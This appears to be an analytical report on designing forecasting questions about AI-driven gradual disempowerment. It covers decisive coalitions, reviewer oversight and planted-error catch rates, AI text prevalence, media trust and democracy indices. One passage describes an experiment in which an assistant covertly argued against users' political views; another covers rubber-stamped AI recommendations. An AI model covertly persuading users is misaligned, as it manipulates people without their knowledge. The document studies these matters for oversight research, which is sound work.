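Kulveit and colleagues, who warned of gradual disempowerment, also propose ways to track it in the economy, culture and politics, but most of their measures could rise for harmless reasons.

| Area | Proposed measures | A harmless reason for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending that nobody supervises | Managers delegate purchasing but can take it back whenever they like |
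| Culture | Share of widely consumed content made mainly by AI; how common close relationships with AI are | Artists use AI to carry out ideas of their own |
| Politics | Complexity of legislation; role of AI in courts, policymaking and security | Lawmakers are regulating more complicated industries |

They also suggest measuring how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. This measures the harm most directly, but it needs a realistic baseline. Even without AI, a majority of citizens can't reliably make a particular company switch off a data centre, because the law protects the company too. A forecasting question should therefore be about how far people's influence has fallen since a stated year, not whether they have full control.

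The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's growing role in economic, cultural and social systems, along with related news. It is a convenient source of data, but AI's influence can grow without people's influence shrinking.

### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose tracking which groups of people or machines can settle a decision. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, calls such a group a decisive coalition, meaning that it gets its way whenever its members agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. The proposed measures are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

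Suppose a committee decides planning applications by majority vote.

| Committee | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Average human share | Coalitions with no humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| Three people | 3 | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 60% | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 40% | 1 |

Shrinking the committee from five people to three leaves the human share at 100%, so the change is visible only in the size of the coalitions. Each time an AI system replaces one of the five people, the human share falls by 20 percentage points. The third replacement matters most, because the AI systems can then approve an application that both remaining people oppose. If two of the systems run on the same model, they will probably vote alike, and people may lose control earlier than the table indicates.

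Moon and Boudreaux also describe agenda control, in which AI shapes the options people choose from. For example, five people might still vote, but only on ten applications that an AI system selected from a hundred. The first row of the table still describes their vote accurately. The count changes only if the resolver treats the selection as part of the decision. To succeed, an application then has to be selected by the AI system and get votes from three people, so the AI system can block it alone.

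In the model, the erosion ends when a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also meet this condition, so a forecasting question about AI has to specify who is in the coalition.

A question writer could use these counts for a body with written voting rules, such as a planning committee or a company board. They are much less useful where one official has the formal power to decide but always follows the software's recommendation. That official is then the only minimal coalition, so the measured human share is 100%.

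### Power over outcomes

A different approach is to measure how much a person's actions can change what happens. In information theory, "empowerment" is the capacity of the channel between someone's actions and the state of the world. If eight buttons reliably produce eight different results, the person pressing them has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) objects that this number is not clearly related to people's ability to attain goals. It proposes measuring that ability across a wide range of possible goals instead, an idea that *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) had already developed.

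An advantage of the new measure is that it can be used without knowing people's goals, which change and are hard to infer. But it needs a model of how the world would respond to each person's actions. Researchers can write one for a small simulated world, but nobody has one for a whole country, so the measure can't yet resolve a question about society.

To be empowered, people also need to know what their options do. The forum post gives the example of someone who has a remote control for the universe but isn't particularly empowered, because nobody has explained the buttons. It suggests checking whether people can predict what a system will do and asking them whether they feel disempowered. Surveys are cheap to run, but they miss any loss of influence that people haven't noticed.

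### What happens in conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues found evidence of such unnoticed losses in their study of Claude conversations. Users who had apparently acted against their own values rated those conversations worse than average. But users who had apparently come to believe something false and acted on it rated theirs better than average, so a satisfaction survey would have counted those conversations as successes.

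The study's 1.5 million conversations took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. An AI model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of potential harm. The rates come from Anthropic's published summary.

| Potential harm | What "severe" means | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
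| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically hands over moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never come back to tell the assistant.

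Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the rising trend described earlier comes from more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate. The rate rose within the riskiest topics as well as overall, so a shift towards those topics can't fully explain the increase. Signs of actual harm also rose in mid-2025 but fell at the end of the period.

These rates depend on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. If software use doubled and other use stayed the same, the overall rate would fall by roughly a quarter. A question that uses these rates should fix the mix of topics or ask about one topic.

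Second, small rating errors matter a great deal when cases are rare. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level separates "moderate" from "severe". If the model wrongly labelled 1 in 2,000 conversations as severe distortions of belief, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the severe cases in the table. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. They have published their prompts, so other companies could run the same test, although different assistants attract different users.

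Exact figures for every chatbot wouldn't show whether society as a whole had lost influence. Sharma and colleagues define empowerment relative to a person's situation, so a prisoner who understands that situation and acts on their own values counts as empowered. By that standard, a population could remain empowered while its government ignored it. The researchers acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much of the harm they measure.

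Individual losses also can't simply be added up. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* notes that humanity has no central authority or explicit goals, and that its resilience has depended on its many parts failing in different ways. Suppose chatbots persuade 2% of voters to switch between two parties. The result stays the same if half switch in each direction, but the gap between the parties changes by 4 points if they all switch in the same direction. The share of distorted conversations could be the same in both cases.

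### People who approve everything

Oversight inside an institution is easier to measure, because many institutions record what the software recommended and what the official decided. But these records can overstate oversight, because an official can approve a recommendation without checking it, which critics call rubber-stamping. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers spent as little as twenty seconds approving a target proposed by an AI system, and used that time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic.

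Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Even a reviewer who has all four may stop paying attention. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) explains that people who watch a reliable system for a long time become less sensitive to anything unusual, and that some trust its decisions even when they contradict common sense. Expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

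An obvious measure of oversight is the overrule rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) lists it among the trends to watch, along with how much time people have to decide and how many tasks the AI system handles. But the overrule rate can fall either because the AI makes fewer mistakes or because reviewers catch fewer of them. In this invented example, reviewers see 1,000 recommendations a year and overrule only wrong ones.

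| | Wrong recommendations | Overruled | Overrule rate | Share of errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 80 | 8% | 80% | 20 |
| Later, if the AI improves | 25 | 20 | 2% | 80% | 5 |
| Later, if reviewers stop checking | 100 | 20 | 2% | 20% | 80 |

The overrule rate falls from 8% to 2% in both futures, although reviewers miss 16 times as many errors in one as in the other.

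Data on programmers are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding tool, Claude Code, let it work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. This could mean weaker oversight, but experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they may have been watching its work and stepping in when necessary. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session in the last months of 2025, but the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so better software probably explains at least part of the fall.

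### Planting errors

The forum post proposes a more direct test, in which reviewers are sent some recommendations known to be wrong and the tester measures the share they flag, called the catch rate. Because every planted recommendation is wrong, the catch rate doesn't change merely because the AI system makes fewer mistakes. If the planted errors are equally hard to spot each year and the catch rate drops from 80% to 20%, the reviewers have become worse at catching errors.

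This doesn't necessarily mean more errors reach the public. If the AI system in the example made only 10 mistakes per 1,000 recommendations and reviewers caught 40% of them, they would miss 6, compared with 20 in the first year. The public would be better off for now, but the institution would be less able to cope if the system started to fail.

A catch rate can also be misleadingly high. Reviewers who find planted errors every day will look harder than they would if mistakes were rare, so the tester should plant only a few at a time. A reviewer who overrules everything will also catch every error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) counts oversight as effective only if it reduces harm, including the harm reviewers cause by intervening. To account for needless overruling, the tester can also plant correct recommendations and subtract the share that reviewers overrule from the catch rate. This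 net catch rate is zero for a reviewer who approves everything or rejects everything.

A reply to the forum post objects that planted errors mainly test for failures that somebody expected and could easily turn into a test case. They can miss what happens after a reviewer spots a problem. Managers may not want to act because admitting a mistake could make them liable, or they may take months to correct it. The objection is right about managers but weaker for incentives that affect the reviewer. An official who is afraid of missing a daily quota will probably approve a planted error as well as a real one if the two look alike. To test how managers respond, the tester can follow each flagged case until the institution corrects it and record how long that takes.

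### A question about suspended benefits

Suppose an AI system recommends which claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, the government should suspend for suspected fraud, and an official must approve each suspension. There appears to be no published catch rate for such decisions, so anyone who wants to ask the question must first get someone to run the test. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government departments for Parliament, would be a good choice because it doesn't answer to the department that runs the benefit.

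Each test includes 600 wrong and 600 correct recommendations. If officials' underlying rates of overruling were 80% for wrong recommendations and 2% for correct ones in both years, the difference between the two years' net catch rates would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points from chance alone. A fall of 10 points would be about four times that. The calculation assumes that the results are independent, so the test should involve many officials with a few files each. The platform should open the question only after the NAO has published the first result, because a rate that starts at 15% has little room to fall.

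> **Part A.** Will the net catch rate for Universal Credit suspensions be at least 10 percentage points lower in 2030 than in 2027? The source is the NAO's first published report on each year's test. Over the whole of each test year, the NAO mixes 600 wrong and 600 correct recommendations to suspend invented claimants' claims into the ordinary work of at least 200 officials, who don't know which files belong to the test. The wrong recommendations imitate documented mistakes, with the same mix of types and difficulty in both years. The net catch rate is the percentage of wrong recommendations that officials overrule minus the percentage of correct ones they overrule. If, before the end of 2030, the department stops requiring an official to approve each suspension, Part A resolves Yes and the platform annuls Part B. Otherwise, if the NAO has not published the 2030 result by 31 December 2031,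 the platform annuls both parts. **Part B.** In at least 10% of the cases in the 2030 test where officials overrule a wrong recommendation, will the department take more than five working days to cancel the suspension? The source is the NAO's first published report on the 2030 test. A suspension never cancelled counts as late. If the report doesn't give this figure, the platform annuls Part B, and Part A stands.

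## Measuring damage to public knowledge

Officials need reliable evidence to catch a wrong recommendation, and voters and consumers need reliable information too. The worry that AI will damage public knowledge covers at least four changes: machines produce more of what is published, people encounter more machine-produced material, they believe more false things, and they stop trusting sources that deserve trust. Each can happen without the others. For example, a website can publish a million AI-written pages that nobody visits.

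### How much text is machine-made

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the most careful estimate for the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive in a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, and found a much lower share. Graphite, a marketing firm, reported a much higher share in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, but counted only new articles. For news, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked 186,000 articles from 1,500 newspapers in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*.

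| Study | Texts counted | Detector | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | The same | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, if dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | 35% |
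| Graphite | New English articles since early 2025 | Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks | About 50% |
| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | Pangram | 9% |

The age of the pages explains much of the gap between Graphite's estimate and the others. The web still holds many pages from before ChatGPT, and excluding them raised the Pew estimate from 10% to 35%. But only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center warns in its methodology that these are not a random subset. Graphite's sample is narrower still, with 55,400 dated pages of at least 100 words that were classified as articles or lists, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

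The gap between 33% and 10% for English pages is more surprising, because both teams ran Open Pangram, a free detector, on the same archive a month apart. Visokay and colleagues ignored pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and they found AI text about twice as often on long pages as on short ones. They also corrected for AI text that the detectors missed. They estimate that Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of English pages without the step that extracts the main text, which is closer to Pew's 10% but still above it. A question on whether AI text would appear on 20% of English web pages by August 2026 could have resolved either way, even if its criteria had named the archive and the detector. The criteria also needed to specify the minimum length, the text extraction method and the score at which a page counts as AI-written.

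Studies also disagree because they treat mixed authorship differently. Graphite counts articles that are primarily AI-generated, while the two web studies also count human text that AI has edited. The choice of detector also affects what counts as mixed. When Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on essays and scientific texts that people had written with AI, Open Pangram flagged 94% of them and Binoculars only 34%.

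Some researchers estimate AI use in scientific papers without labelling individual texts. Liang and colleagues, for instance, infer the share of AI-modified abstracts from changes in word frequency. This works as long as AI models keep favouring the same words. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that the frequency of typical AI words such as "delve" and "tapestry" fell slightly between late 2025 and 2026, from 28 to 26 per 10,000 words. Over the same period, the share of .com pages that their detector flagged rose from 6.6% to 9.4%. A forecasting question that relied on a fixed list of such words would therefore have indicated a decline in AI writing.

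A 2022 forecast shows why the unit matters. According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a report from Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Every estimate in the table is far lower. But "online content" could also include videos, social media posts and spam, so someone could still argue that the forecast came true.

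### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI texts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake. The share it flags overall is

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

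Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 72% for Open Pangram on one set of English AI texts. The detector's false-positive rate was 4.5% on English pages from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI text. The table applies these rates to a hypothetical first year, then shows what would happen if newer models wrote in a style that the detector recognised only half the time.

| | First year | Later year |
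|---|---|---|
| True share of AI text | 30% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 72% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Share flagged | 24.8% | 22.7% |
| Estimate using the first year's error rates | 30% | 27% |

AI text becomes a third more common, but a resolver who applies the old correction reports a decline.

Researchers can keep checking the false-positive rate on old pages. Sensitivity is harder to check because nobody has a large set of real web pages known to contain text from the latest models. Visokay and colleagues therefore had to assume how the detectors' performance changed after 2021, and they allowed for one shift. Without that shift, their estimate for August 2026 rises from 23.6% to 27.7%, although the model fits the data much worse. When they let the false-positive rate drift from one crawl to the next in a small pilot, the estimate was between 9% and 22%, depending on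 how much drift they allowed, and they could not tell from the data which amount was right. Their published range of 22.9% to 24.4% is therefore too narrow for anyone who doubts the single shift.

The problem is worse in languages other than English. In tests, Open Pangram detected only 36% of non-English AI texts, while Pangram 4, a commercial detector from the same company, detected 71% of the same texts. A question about prevalence should probably cover only English text for now.

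Pangram 4 also seems to raise fewer false alarms. It flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, whereas Open Pangram flagged 1,593. But Pangram 4 is a commercial product, and the company could update or withdraw it, which would prevent a resolver in 2030 from repeating the measurement. Anyone can save a copy of Open Pangram to keep the method constant. Newer AI models may still produce text that the saved copy misses, so the resolver also needs fresh examples of known origin.

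False alarms matter much less in the newspaper study, because Pangram wrongly flagged only 0.08% of human texts in a test that Russell and colleagues cite. If Pangram detected 90% of the articles containing AI text, the true share of such articles would be 10%, slightly above the 9.1% it flagged.

### What people read

Most AI-generated articles don't appear in Google results or ChatGPT's answers, according to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*, which describes Graphite's earlier research. Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online* reports that people wrote 86% of the articles among Google's top results.

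Links between websites show a similar pattern. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, but 11.6% of pages on the most connected ones. The most connected sites hold about 4% of pages, yet someone following links at random would spend about 30% of their time there. A count of pages therefore gives too much weight to sites with few visitors.

People don't follow links at random, though, and much of what they read isn't on an ordinary web page. Common Crawl leaves out text inside apps and behind logins, including many of the major social networks. The Reuters Institute (2026) reports that social media and video networks are now the most widely used source of news. 60% of US adults say they read the AI summaries above search results, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries at the top* (2026). Those summaries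 could reach more readers than millions of obscure AI-written pages, but none of the estimates above include them.

### From exposure to belief

People don't always believe what they read. Most evidence that AI can change people's minds comes from experiments in which researchers assign them a conversation on a chosen topic. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two such experiments with 19,145 participants and found that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

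Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion by a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They built an assistant, had participants use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups kept an ordinary assistant, but one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

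| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% range for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |

This is partly because the covert arguments rarely reached anyone. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

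But low exposure can't explain the whole difference. A forecaster who multiplied the share of people exposed (60%) by the effect of the open conversation (0.36 standard deviations) would have predicted a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, more than six times the actual result. Users whose earlier chats suggested the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views didn't shift by a larger amount. The covert messages were also short. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

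A determined company might do better than Velez and colleagues, who gave their assistant restrained instructions and didn't train it to persuade. Their participants also knew they were in a study. But they chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, and users still rated the covert assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

The experiment measured opinions on a policy, so it doesn't show whether anyone came to believe something false. AI can also correct false beliefs. A review that Velez and colleagues cite found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. A forecasting question about false beliefs therefore needs an annual survey of the public that repeats the same factual questions. Neither the amount of AI text nor the number of people who see it is a good substitute.

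### Why falling trust is hard to interpret

Trust has the longest data series of the four. Gallup asks Americans how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly", and counts those who answer "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The older figures below come from Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* and *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*, and the latest from Fischer (2026), *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*.

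| Year | Americans who trust the media |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 68–72% |
| 1997 | 53% |
| 2016 | 32% |
| 2020 | 40% |
| 2024 | 31% |
| 2025 | 28% |
| 2026 | 33% |

Nearly all of the decline in trust came before ChatGPT. Trust was one point higher in 2026 than in 2016, although AI text had spread from almost no web pages to about a quarter of them. A question written in 2022 on whether trust would fall below 30% would have resolved Yes in 2025, a year before trust recovered. Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, attributes the recovery mainly to a sharp increase among Republicans, which suggests that party politics affects these figures more than AI does.

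Surveys also give different results. The Reuters Institute's 2026 report puts trust in news at 37% across 48 countries and regions, the lowest since its series began in 2015, and University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* adds that trust fell in 29 of them. FTVLive's *Trust in Journalism Continues to Decline* (2026) gives the Reuters figure for the United States as 25%, which is 8 points below Gallup's. The Reuters survey asks a different question from Gallup's, whether people trust the news most of the time. It is also conducted online, and bots may answer some online surveys.

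To attribute a fall in trust to AI, researchers need a comparison. One option is to look at other institutions. Average confidence in US institutions has been below 30% for five years in a row, according to Saad's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026), so low trust in the media may be part of a wider disillusionment. A better option is to compare people who differ in their exposure to AI text, much as economists compare workers in more and less exposed occupations. Suppose trust in the local newspaper falls by 10 points in towns where the paper starts publishing AI-written articles and by 7 points in similar towns where it doesn't. AI then accounts for about 3 points of the fall. (The trust condition in HS30b has no such comparison.)

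Even a fall in trust in the news that AI caused could be sensible, because readers ought to trust the news less if it becomes less accurate. A hypothetical survey shows people a mix of true and false news reports and asks which ones they believe.

| | Before | After, if readers become careful | After, if readers become cynical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the true reports | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Believe the false reports | 40% | 15% | 40% |
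| Difference | 40 points | 55 points | 10 points |

Belief in the news falls in both futures, but careful readers become better at telling true reports from false ones, while cynical readers become much worse. A survey that measured only trust would count both as damage. A question about harm should use the difference in the last row, and the reports used each year should be similarly hard to judge.

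### A question about newspapers

Gallup's figure could resolve a question within minutes, but a Yes would reveal little about AI or what people know. An estimate of AI text on the web could also resolve a question if the criteria specify the whole procedure, because Common Crawl and Open Pangram are public. But that estimate would measure only text, much of which nobody reads and some of which is accurate. Good questions about exposure and false belief will require new surveys first.

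Newspapers are a promising compromise because people read them and newsrooms can often provide records of how they produced an article. Those records matter because readers can't reliably identify AI text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case. Newspapers also rarely disclose AI use. When Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles, only 7 disclosed it.

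Auditors with access to drafts and reporters can correct the detector's estimate. Suppose the detector flags 20% of articles, and the auditors find that AI wrote 90% of the flagged articles they check and 10% of the unflagged ones. The estimated share of AI-written articles is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. If newer models evade the detector, the auditors will find more AI articles among the unflagged ones, so the estimate stays accurate. If they check 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged articles, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1 point for 2,000 articles chosen at random.

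The same audit can test whether AI articles are less accurate. If about one article in ten contains a serious error, a gap of 5 percentage points between AI articles and the rest would be more than three standard errors. Newspapers may use AI for easier assignments, such as sports results, so the fact-checkers should compare articles on similar subjects. Newspapers that agree to an audit may use AI more carefully than others, and the result applies only to them.

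Reaching a threshold of 25% in 2030 would require growth of about 3 percentage points a year from the 9% of articles that Pangram flagged in 2025, or slightly more, because the 9% includes articles that AI only partly wrote. The platform should open the question after the research team publishes a first audit for June 2027, and adjust the threshold if the result is far from 9%.

> **Part A.** Will AI have written at least 25% of the articles that the 200 US newspapers listed below publish in June 2030? The university team named below draws 20,000 of the articles at random and runs the copy of Open Pangram that it saved in June 2027, with the same text extraction and cut-off score. Auditors then use drafts and interviews to classify 500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged articles, chosen at random. An article counts as written by AI if AI drafted or rewrote at least half of the published words. To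 calculate the share, the team weights the auditors' results by the proportions of flagged and unflagged articles in the full sample. The source is the team's first published report. The platform annuls both parts if fewer than 150 of the newspapers take part, if the auditors leave more than 5% of the 2,000 articles unclassified, or if the team has not published the report by 31 December 2031. Otherwise the team excludes any unclassified articles. **Part B.** Will the share of articles with a serious factual error be at least 5 percentage points higher among those that AI wrote than among the others? Fact-checkers check every article that the auditors classified, without knowing how the newspapers produced it. An error is serious if it changes the answer to who did what, when, where or how many. The team uses the same weights as in Part A and adjusts for differences in subject with the method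 it published alongside the 2027 audit. If the report doesn't give this comparison, the platform annuls only Part B.

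## Democracy indices and market concentration as measures of power

Well-informed voters can still lose influence if a few officials or companies gain power at everyone else's expense. Political scientists have long measured how far governments concentrate power, and competition regulators do the same for markets. Nobody designed their indices with AI in mind, but clear scales and long histories make them suitable for forecasting questions.

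### From experts' ratings to a score

V-Dem, whose classifications HS30b relied on, asks experts on each country to rate specific features of its politics. According to V-Dem, at least five experts typically rate each indicator. For one indicator, they rate how free and fair a national election was, on a scale from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 4 (no significant problems).

A plain average of the ratings would depend on which experts answered, because a strict expert's 2 may mean the same as a lenient expert's 3. V-Dem estimates how strict each expert is from overlapping ratings, since some experts rate several countries and some rate the same hypothetical cases. Its statistical model adjusts for these differences and gives less weight to experts whose ratings tend to move in the opposite direction from their colleagues'. It produces a best estimate with an uncertainty interval, which is usually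 wider when the experts disagree more.

V-Dem then combines the indicators into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index has five components: the share of citizens who can vote, whether officials are elected, freedom of association, freedom of expression, and clean elections. It is the average of two versions, one that adds the components and one that multiplies them, so a country with completely fraudulent elections scores zero on the multiplied version. The Liberal Democracy Index also covers civil liberties and how well parliament and the courts can restrain the government.

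Analysts at Freedom House, an American organisation, meet to agree on scores for political rights and civil liberties. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) also rates political participation and political culture. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America’s democracy* (2026) compares their results for the United States.

| Index | Scale | 2024 | 2025 | Fall as share of scale | US category in 2025 |
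|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy | 0–1 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 18% | Electoral democracy, down from liberal democracy |
| Freedom House | 0–100 | 84 | 81 | 3% | Free |
| EIU | 0–10 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 2% | Flawed democracy |

All three scores fell, but by very different amounts. Much of V-Dem's fall came from weaker checks on the president, which count for less in a broader index. The United States dropped out of the EIU's top category in 2016 and V-Dem's in 2025, while Freedom House still rates it free. A question on whether the country would "lose its status as a full democracy" could therefore have three answers, depending on the index.

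V-Dem estimates a 68% chance that the true US liberal democracy score in 2025 was between 0.51 and 0.62. If the errors are roughly normal, there is about a 30% chance that the true score was above 0.60. Anyone writing a question on whether the score would fall below 0.60 should therefore specify that V-Dem's best estimate determines the answer.

Experts rate elections only in election years, so the US scores for 2025 still use ratings of the 2024 elections. This limited how far the US score on the Electoral Democracy Index could fall in 2025.

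### A ready-made threshold for slow decline

The V-Dem Institute uses the term "autocratization" for a country becoming less democratic, whatever its starting point. It identifies an episode when a country's score on the Electoral Democracy Index falls by more than 0.01 in a year and the falls add up to more than 0.1 within several years. It treats smaller changes as fluctuations.

By default, *get_eps*, the software function that finds the episodes, ends an episode if the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.1 more gradually, or if it hardly changes for five years. The following figures are invented.

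| Year | Electoral democracy score | Total fall since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.80 | |
| 2027 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| 2028 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 2029 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 2030 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 2031 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

The episode starts in 2027, but nobody can identify it until V-Dem publishes the 2031 scores in 2032. If a question asked whether an episode would start by the end of 2028, the answer would look like No until 2032, when it would become Yes. As with the 1.5°C limit, the criteria need a deadline for the start of the decline and a later date for resolving the question.

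By this rule, 44 countries with 41% of the world's population were autocratizing at the end of 2025, and 18 were becoming more democratic. The number of autocratizing countries was down from a record 50 in 2021. Using a falling count to resolve a question about democratic improvement can be misleading, because episodes in Russia and Türkiye ended when their governments had established stable autocracies.

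The V-Dem Institute counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, but given measurement error, the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105. The size of the global decline also depends on the averaging method. Democracy is back to its 1995 level when averaged across countries, and to its 1978 level when weighted by population. V-Dem's steering committee, using the same data, stresses that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015.

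V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, and the count for 2021 has risen since it was first published. A question therefore has to specify which release resolves it. Our World in Data, which republishes the episodes, expects its next update in March 2027.

### Are the experts getting stricter?

These indices depend heavily on judgment, and raters' standards can change over time. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng therefore looked at outcomes that are easier to count. Ruling parties lost elections about as often in recent years as in the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached a term limit seriously tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. More journalists were jailed, but fewer were murdered. An index of 12 countable indicators was close to its highest level ever in 2020, although average V-Dem and Freedom House scores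 had declined modestly.

Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that such counts miss, or the experts may have become stricter. V-Dem's model can correct for one expert who is always stricter than the others, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. If all the experts become stricter, the measured change is the real change plus the change in their standards. News coverage of democratic decline has grown, so experts may notice more abuses or judge the same abuse more harshly.

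V-Dem researchers replied that they saw little sign of this. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues concede in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the model probably couldn't correct for experts all becoming stricter at the same time. But general pessimism should lower scores nearly everywhere, and between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined, while 11 clearly improved and more than 100 showed no clear change. Few experts revised their earlier ratings, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic.

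Knutsen and colleagues also criticise the countable index. It gives a missing term limit the same weight as a complete lack of voting rights, and 43% of its yearly country scores lack at least a quarter of the indicators. Easy agreement doesn't make a measure valid. Everyone can agree on whether a country has "democratic" in its name, but North Korea does. Freedom House's reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, likewise attributes the different results to the range of indicators used.

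Little and Meng point out in their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, that none of these tests directly measures a shared drift in standards. They also ask why leaders who have weakened people's rights aren't staying in power longer. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues estimated democracy scores from observable data and got nearly the same trend as Little and Meng, but took it as evidence of backsliding. Little and Meng reply that the decline is well within the margin of error. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how much evidence a claim of global decline needs.

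An experiment has since tested one version of the bias. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts and asked about half of them to think about democracy worldwide before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), their ratings averaged 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the other experts, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same prompt did make experts significantly more pessimistic about their country's restaurants, with an average of 0.63, compared with 0.71 for the others.

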